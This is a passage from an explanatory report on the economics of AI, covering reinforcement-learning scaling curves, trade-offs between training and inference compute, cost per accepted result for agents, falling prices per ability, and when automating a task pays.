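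To find out how performance grows with this kind of training, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and because the S-curve gave more stable fits:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

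R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A developer can use A to judge how good the model can get, and C_mid and B to judge how much compute that takes.

The next table compares two invented training recipes. Both start at 20% and have a B of 2. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours.

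| GPU-hours | Success with the 60% ceiling | Success with the 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28% | 35% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 16,000 | 58% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 59% | 50% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. Training with longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches had the same two effects. In one early experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

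A better starting model also helped. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters beat the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The comparison leaves out the larger model's pretraining, so it doesn't show which model took less compute overall.

The team tested the curve's forecasts by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely, and three repeated smaller runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another. But this forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The curve can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but there is little evidence that it can predict the result of a run a thousand times larger.

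*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws were fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs and matched them almost perfectly. The runs then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well for mathematics and for average scores but were less reliable for coding and planning.

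The choice between the laws can greatly affect a budget. In the table, the recipe with the 60% ceiling gains exactly 12 points with each doubling from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours. A developer who extended that trend would expect 76% at 32,000 GPU-hours but get 59%.

Gains on the training subject may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore needs tests from outside the training subjects to estimate what the run is worth.

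### When another round of reinforcement learning pays

Ord compares the returns to training and inference using two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Each shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, as compute increases roughly a hundredfold. More inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning thus raised the score about half as much for the same proportional increase in compute. At that rate, using 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as using 3 times as much for inference, and 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning is equivalent to about 100 times as much for inference. Later comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, roughly fit the same rule.

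A developer can use this rule to calculate when more training saves money. Suppose the developer spent $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would cost another $9 million and let the model reach the same level of ability with a third as many tokens, which cuts the running cost at that level by two-thirds. The extra training more than pays for itself if the developer would otherwise have spent over $13.5 million on running the model.

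| Increase in reinforcement learning | Extra cost | Running cost above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | $13.5 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | $135 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | $1.35 billion |

The first step raises the total training cost by only 9%, but the last multiplies it by 5.5. Developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the two were about equal for its Grok 4. Ord concluded that cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that longer reasoning was the main form of scaling left.

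Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000 because the compute axes of OpenAI's graphs have no numbers and the slopes rest on a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one in their experiments, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of extra inference would have solved before. Finally, Ord's conclusion depended on the view that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's steep fall in loss in 2026 is evidence against that.

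The table's break-even points would fall if a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning were worth more than a threefold increase in tokens. But each further tenfold increase would cost ten times as much as the one before, so a developer would need a much larger volume of use to justify it.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference is to let the model write more tokens before it answers, so that it can plan, check its steps and start again after a mistake. Ord finds that on many reasoning benchmarks, a hundredfold increase in inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%. That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase, though some combinations of model and test level off sooner.

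A model can also attempt the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the success rate per attempt is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one right answer, and 44 attempts give a 99% chance. If the rate is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance, and it takes 459 attempts to reach 99%.

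This formula has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged, rather than applied to a benchmark's average success rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of the benchmark and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, for which the formula gives 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and it can't rise above 50% with any number of attempts.

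In practice, later gains from extra attempts come slowly. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Roughly doubling the share solved took a thousand times as many attempts.

Repeated attempts are useful only if a person or program can recognize a right answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include a right answer 65% of the time, but choosing one of them at random will still succeed only 10% of the time. Programs can check some work almost perfectly, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof, but most checks make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. At the same 10% success rate, it accepts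 an average of 10 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so only 69% of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. At a 1% success rate, that share drops to 17%.

Without a checker, a system can generate several answers and take the most common one. This works when wrong answers differ from one another. But if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong one. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the chance of getting at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude, but majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

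Reinforcement learning can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem before and after training. In mathematics, training usually raised success on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, probably because the trained model tries fewer approaches. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, it averaged 2.66 different approaches per question, compared with 3.24 before training. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both single-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. A developer that plans to use many attempts should therefore test models with many attempts, because the model with the best single-attempt score may not be the one that solves the most problems.

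### Trading training compute for inference compute

More training and more inference can both raise performance, so a developer can partly replace one with the other. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI described several techniques for doing this. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model that used extra inference well could beat a model 14 times its size on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was the better use of compute.

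Ord cites estimates from Andy Jones in 2021 and from Epoch AI that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference. At that rate, a 10-fold increase in training is worth about a 32-fold increase in inference. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on training, or spend $10 million and make up the difference with longer reasoning. The smaller training run saves $90 million but adds about 31 times the better-trained model's running cost. It is the better choice only if running the better-trained model would cost less than about $2.9 million in total. A laboratory with a few hard problems might choose less training and more inference, while a company with millions of customers should usually choose more training.

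Spending on inference is more flexible than spending on training. A developer must commit its training budget before it knows how much demand there will be, but it can add inference later and use it only on difficult requests. It can also turn some of the recurring cost of inference back into a fixed one by training smaller, cheaper models on reasoning that a large model has already written, as Epoch AI notes.

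Recent work suggests that more inference can replace better training only up to a point. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), whom METR quotes, found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens on tasks older models could do. If an older model has no realistic chance of completing a task, no amount of inference can replace better training.

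### The cost per accepted result

A price per token or per attempt says little about the cost of finished work. If a firm retries until a result passes its check, it needs an average of 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate, and it has to check each one. The cost per accepted result is therefore

(attempt cost + checking cost) / success rate

METR describes a version without the checking cost, which Erol and colleagues (2025) call the cost-of-pass.

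Suppose one agent costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while another costs $20 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each result, the first agent costs $14/0.4, or $35, per accepted result, and the second costs $30/0.8, or $37.50. The second agent is cheaper per accepted result only when checking costs more than $12. If checking costs $30, the first agent costs $85 per accepted result and the second costs $62.50. If software checks the work for free, the first costs $10 and the second costs $25.

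A firm can use the same formula to decide how long a model should reason. The next table follows a pattern that Ord describes as common, in which each tenfold increase in inference adds 30 percentage points to the success rate.

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per result, free checking | Cost per result, $10 checking | Cost per result, $50 checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 | $50.50 | $250.50 |
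| $1 | 50% | $2 | $22 | $102 |
| $10 | 80% | $12.50 | $25 | $75 |

If checking costs nothing, the firm should use many short attempts. As the cost of checking rises, longer reasoning becomes worthwhile because it leaves fewer failed attempts for people to read.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the check catches every mistake. An agent that misunderstands a task may fail the same way every time, so a firm will often let it try once and give failures to a person. The expected cost is then the cost of the attempt and the check, plus the person's fee multiplied by the agent's failure rate. METR notes that GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, includes review and rework in its cost estimates in a similar way. If a person would charge $100 for the task, the total is $74 with the $4 agent from the earlier example and $50 with the $20 agent, so the $20 agent is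 now the cheaper choice. If the check misses mistakes, the total also includes the cost of the damage they do.

### Do agents become too expensive on long tasks?

Long tasks can cost far more than short ones because agents fail at them more often. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on each task and fits a curve of each agent's success against task length.

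Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours, and its chance of success halves with every two hours added to the task's length. The agent costs $5 for each hour the task would take a person, the person charges $120 an hour, and checking is free.

| Task length | Agent's success rate | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $20 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $80 | $480 |
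| 8 hours | 6% | $640 | $960 |
| 12 hours | 1.6% | $3,840 | $1,440 |

Halving the agent's price would cut the cost of the 12-hour task to $1,920, still more than the person charges. Doubling the agent's time horizon to four hours would cut the cost to $480. A firm could also split the task into six two-hour parts and check each before starting the next, which would cost $120 plus the cost of checking, though some tasks can't be divided this way.

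In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimates the hourly costs of AI models from a graph that METR published with GPT-5. The graph shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget per task, and Ord divides the spending by the time horizon. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their full time horizons, they cost much more: $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord sees moderate evidence that progress in time horizons partly reflects rapidly growing spending, so that an ability may be too expensive to use when it first appears.

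The sample is small, and Ord warns that METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, an expensive model. The trend looks steep because of those models.

In METR's data on individual tasks, by contrast, successful runs by frontier models near their 50% time horizons cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and the share has not risen as models have improved. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slows the growth in time horizons. Total costs have risen mainly because models now complete longer tasks, for which people also charge more.

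Much of the disagreement arises because Ord treats a spending limit as the typical cost. To reach its full time horizon, a model must also succeed at some tasks much longer than that horizon, and the limit must be high enough to pay for them. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The method therefore overstates the cost of an ordinary task, by a factor that varies between models.

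The 3% figure has its own bias, because models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs raises the figure for several reasoning models, though it stays below the human cost and still shows no upward trend. The figure also leaves out the cost of checking. If a person charges $240 for a two-hour task, 3% of that is $7.20. If the agent succeeds half the time and a person at the same hourly rate spends ten minutes checking each attempt, each accepted result costs about $54. If checking takes an hour, each accepted result costs about $254, which is more than the person charges to do the task. On this evidence, the cost of inference seldom makes an agent uneconomic at tasks it can do half the time, but the cost of checking may well do so.

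Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a task that is too expensive for an agent today may soon be affordable. This does not conflict with Ord's claim, which is about the price of the newest abilities. A firm that can wait a year should give more weight to Epoch AI's trend, and one that needs the best available model now should look at the launch price.

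For work that can always be improved, such as making a program run faster, METR compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better choice below that budget because they make quick early gains, and people are the better choice above it because they keep improving the result as the budget grows. An agent can therefore be much more cost-effective than a person with a $100 budget but less so with $10,000.

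### What companies paid in 2026

Companies' AI bills rose sharply in 2026. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the whole year by April. An Nvidia vice president said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. But his team researches deep learning, so its bill may include experiments as well as AI agents.

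In June, Uber limited AI spending to $1,500 a month per employee, shortly after an executive said the productivity gains were unclear compared with the cost. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, also reports that the heaviest-spending businesses in an index by the corporate expense company Ramp paid about $7,500 a month per employee. For an employee who costs $120 an hour, spending $1,500 breaks even if AI saves 12.5 hours a month, or 8% of a 160-hour working month. Spending $7,500 breaks even at 62.5 hours, or 39%.

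These bills record total spending, not the cost of each result, so they do not settle the dispute about agents' costs. If the price of a task falls tenfold and employees run 30 times as many tasks, the bill triples. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't*, expects prices to fall while bills stay high. Hale (2026), in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Even if they do, agents might not cost more than people for the same work, because each developer might produce far more.

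The bills show that firms had given employees incentives to use tokens without knowing what the firms got in return. Amazon ranked employees by token use, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how, by October, consultants writing about AI had shifted their focus from whether it works to whether firms can sustain the spending.

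Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but may not recover from falling behind. This is a reasonable case for a generous budget while a firm is learning which tasks suit AI, but it is weaker if the firm does not measure results, because it then learns little from the extra spending. A uniform limit also does not account for results. Two employees may each spend $1,500 a month, one on 100 accepted results at $15 each and the other on ten at $150 each. The first may deserve a larger budget and the second a smaller one, unless each of the second employee's results would have taken a person several hours.

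## Projecting how fast the cost of a given ability falls

A scaling law describes one way of training a model and measures compute in operations. The cost in dollars also depends on how many operations a dollar buys and on the seller's markup. Methods, chips and prices change from year to year, so a task that is far too expensive for an AI system today may be cheap in two years. A firm or developer that can estimate how fast the cost is falling can work out how long it would have to wait for the task to become affordable.

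The yearly improvements multiply. Suppose that in one year better algorithms cut the operations needed for a result to a third, chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and competition lowers prices by another factor of 1.5. The cost of the result then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75, but better algorithms contributed only the factor of 3.

### Better constants and better exponents

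A new training method can lower the whole loss curve or make it steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by their compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with C operations, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). The gain is the same at every scale if the new method only lowers the curve (a better constant), but grows with C if it makes the curve steeper (a better exponent).

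Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/C^0.15 under the old method. One new method keeps this exponent but needs only a third of the compute. Another matches the old method at 10¹⁸ operations but has an exponent of 0.18. Setting its loss equal to the old method's gives

f(C) = (C/10¹⁸)^(1 − 0.15/0.18)

so its gain grows as the sixth root of compute.

| Compute with the old method | Compute with the better constant | Compute with the better exponent | Gain from the better exponent |
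|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | none |
| 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 times |
| 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 10 times |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 32 times |

A developer who tested both methods at 10¹⁸ operations would choose the one with the better constant. To match an old run of 10²⁴ operations, the developer would then need more than three times as much compute as with the other method.

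A one-time improvement in the exponent can also look like continuing progress, because the gain grows as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain in the last column rises by 27% a year without any further improvement to the method.

### How much less compute training takes

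Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that matching AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year. They thought this figure could greatly understate the progress, because it counts only improvements made after the result was first achieved, and reaching it with much older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute.

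In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of historical language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Changes in the formula's exponents seemed to contribute almost nothing, so they left those changes out of the main version. This agreed with Hestness and colleagues' 2017 finding that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

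Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a different conclusion by experiment. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it represents word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. The combined gain over an LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the transformer, was 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was below 100-fold.

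Scale could explain most of the gap between 100 and 22,000. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor to 29-fold at a loss of 2.5. Transformers with and without the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent. When the team extended the curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, correcting the 2020 advice on model size and data gave 3.7-fold, and the other improvements gave 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360, and the first two factors account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress could be as little as 20-fold.

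These experiments are good evidence that the gain depends on scale, but the factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team also didn't test the effect of training text, which Patel and Han consider the main source of recent progress in pretraining. Ho and colleagues' statistical method can attribute gains from scale to the passage of time, because newer models usually also had more compute.

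The yearly rate also depends on the model used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing budgets gain about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of 2, so the rate is zero. If a single architectural change produced most of the progress up to 2023, extending the trend assumes that somebody will find another change of similar size.

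Algorithmic progress could also slow if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which ability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With algorithm quality at 100 and compute at 10, ability is 100. Doubling algorithm quality leaves ability at 100, while doubling compute raises it to 400. But researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to grow. Had they expected it to stay fixed, they might have found other methods.

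### How fast prices have fallen

Prices for running models have fallen faster than these estimates for training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price then available. For their main estimate, they included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and used a regression to measure how fast the price fell at a constant score. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and on competition mathematics. It fell at a similar rate on software engineering, but that estimate is much less certain because the data covered only 19 models.

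To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since many companies can sell access to the same model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided the fall in price for a given ability by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline by a factor of about 3 a year. This figure covers every technical improvement outside hardware, including better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation from larger models.

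A later Epoch AI study, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks. It found that the cost of a given score had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. According to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games of skill and 16 to 19 for mathematics. It fell by a factor of about 75 a year when a model first reached a score, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

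The leading example comes from the fast early phase. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price, or about 80-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye also report that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing has. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, as their other comparisons suggest, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the fall in AI prices must therefore have come from something other than cheaper chips.

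A broader price index gives a much lower figure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of ability and matched it with 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a constant ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that cost about the same as the models they surpassed. A firm that keeps the same model will therefore miss most of the savings, but a firm that switches has to test each new model on the firm's own work.

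### Why the figures differ

| Source | What became cheaper | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given performance | 2.5 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute, compared with an LSTM on growing budgets | 2.1 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | The same, without hardware and competition | about 3 |
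| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 |
| Zhu | The average posted price per token at a given ability | 1.7 |

Roodman follows the cheapest good model while Zhu averages over the whole market, but that difference in method does not explain the gap between 13 and 1.7. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of ability. That price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for models above the median ability of January 2025, and about 2.3, with wide uncertainty, for those above the 75th percentile. The two studies also cover different periods and levels of ability, and weighting may matter too, because Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, including models that few people buy. In a check on 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell by a factor of 7 a year when models were weighted equally and 22 when they were weighted by use,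 though both figures are very uncertain. Similarly, *The Price of Progress* reports a fall almost half as large when it includes models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

Price per token also differs from price per task, since a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. *The Price of Progress* and Roodman account for this, but Zhu's main index does not. Zhu tried to build an index per completed task but could not establish whether prices had fallen. The token counts all came from one measurement in summer 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. This inconclusive result is therefore not evidence against the figure of 13.

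The rate of decline also depends on the test and score chosen. *The Price of Progress* reports that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for those in the lowest. A firm with an undemanding task should not expect prices to fall as fast as they do for the best models, partly because the models that can do its work may already be cheap.

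Prices can also fall without any change in costs. A seller with no rivals may charge a high margin and cut it when competitors arrive, or a seller may accept losses to win customers. Neither kind of price cut can continue indefinitely. Posted prices also leave out private discounts, so large customers may have seen a faster or slower fall than the public data show.

All the price studies measure the cost of catching up with an ability that some model already has. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but only after somebody has paid for the larger model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and reason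 for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on these two trends, says they make it harder to prepare for new abilities, because evaluators have to test an ability while it is still expensive, although it may be cheap soon afterwards.

### Calculating the wait

If the cost of a result falls by the same factor every year, the time until it becomes affordable is

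t = ln(current cost / affordable cost) / ln(annual factor)

Suppose an AI system produces a result for $200, but a firm can afford only $2. The cost must fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, that takes ln 100 / ln 10, or 2 years. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it takes about 4.2 years.

| Annual factor | Wait if 10 times too expensive | Wait if 100 times too expensive | Wait if 1,000 times too expensive |
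|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13.0 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

An error in the current cost changes the firm's wait much less than an error in the annual factor. If the result costs $400 today instead of $200, and the cost falls by a factor of 10 each year, the wait grows by only about four months.

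That factor also changes with the age of the ability. Suppose the yearly fall in cost slows steadily from a factor of 75 to a factor of 4.7 over the first two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's figures. A new ability that costs 100 times too much then becomes affordable after about 1.4 years, while one that is already two years old takes about three more years, even if the rate slows no further.

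The formula applies only to the part of the cost that is falling. Suppose the agent's work costs $1,000 per result, the firm can afford $10, and a person's check costs $8. That leaves $2 for the agent's work, so its cost has to fall by a factor of 500 instead of 100. If the cost falls tenfold each year, this takes 2.7 years instead of 2. If the check costs $10 or more, cheaper inference can never make the task affordable.

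A developer can use the same method to decide whether to delay a training run. If a run costs $1 billion now, and in a year methods improve by 2.5 times and chips by 1.5 times, the same result will cost $267 million next year. Waiting would save $733 million, so it makes sense only if having the model a year earlier is worth less than that. If only the chips improve, waiting saves $333 million. The decision therefore depends on how much better next year's methods will be than the one the developer would use today, and the historical gain over LSTMs is little help in estimating this.

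### Why spending rises while prices fall

Cheaper AI lowers total spending only if use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls. If use grows as 1/price^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, spending changes as price^(1−ε). A tenfold fall in price raises use 32-fold and spending 3.2-fold if ε is 1.5, but if ε is 0.5, use rises only 3.2-fold and spending falls by about two-thirds. High elasticity is plausible for AI because each price cut makes more tasks worth giving to a model.

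Users also switch to more capable models and let them work longer, so they may not buy the same ability at its new low price. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. A firm can estimate next year's bill by multiplying this year's by the growth in tasks and the growth in tokens per task, then dividing by the fall in the price per token. If tasks grow fourfold, tokens per task grow threefold and the price per token falls by a factor of 1.7, the bill rises sevenfold.

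Developers' spending shows the same pattern. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 each year, and OpenAI's by a factor of 3. If computing gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, four times the spending buys six times as much computation. Developers use some of that computation to train better models and some to serve growing demand. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast.

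### When to distrust a projection

The waiting-time formula needs a current cost, so it cannot forecast when a model will first do something that no model can do yet. An agent that never completes a task has no finite cost per result, even if each attempt becomes ten times cheaper.

Rates from short periods are unreliable because prices fall in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in two of its 18 monthly changes, in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. Someone who measured only 2025 would have forecast a much faster decline than someone who measured only those seven months.

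Leaked test questions can also distort the rate. Zhu found that six benchmarks behaved differently for newer models, which is consistent with some models having seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but a price index also depends on how far apart their abilities are. In the version that used the ability estimates without adjustment, the removal reduced the estimated fall in price from a factor of 2.4 a year to 1.5. The change was smaller in Zhu's preferred version and could have been due to chance.

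A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a sound benchmark may still do worse on a particular firm's work. The firm can avoid this problem by measuring how fast the cost of its own tasks falls. Every few months, it can run a fixed set of real tasks on the cheapest models that meet its standard and record the full cost per accepted result, including checking. If that cost falls from $200 to $60 in six months, it is falling by a factor of about 11 a year, and at that rate it would reach a target of $2 in another 1.4 years. Two measurements are too few to rely on, especially if a new model appeared between them, so the firm should update the estimate after each round.

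## Deciding whether, and how far, to automate a task

Cheaper AI does not make every task worth automating. A firm also has to pay to adapt a model to its own work and keep it running, and it may have too little of that work to recover the cost. Even when automating a task saves money overall, automating the hardest part can cost more than it saves, so the firm has to decide how much of the task to leave to people as well as whether to automate it at all.

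Earlier studies of AI and jobs mostly measured exposure, meaning how far AI might be able to do the tasks in a job. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which exposed tasks firms would save money by automating. They studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, because researchers understood its costs better than those of other kinds of AI.

### Whether automation pays at all

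Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients have not spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera and a trained model could save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year in wages. For engineering alone, they assume the system would cost $1,765,000 to develop and install and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with later costs discounted at 5% a year, the total is $2.9 million. The labor it would replace is worth about $95,000 over the same period, including employer-paid benefits.

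Because most of the system's cost is fixed, whether to automate depends on how much of the work a company has. Each baker's checking is worth about $19,000 over five years, so a company needs about 150 bakers to cover the cost of engineering, and more to cover data and computing. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

To repeat the calculation for the US economy, they found 420 tasks in O*NET, the government's database of occupations, that a vision system might do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker must be to be considered fit for it. They used the answers to estimate how much data and computing a system would need to reach that accuracy, then compared the system's full cost with the pay it would replace in firms of different sizes.

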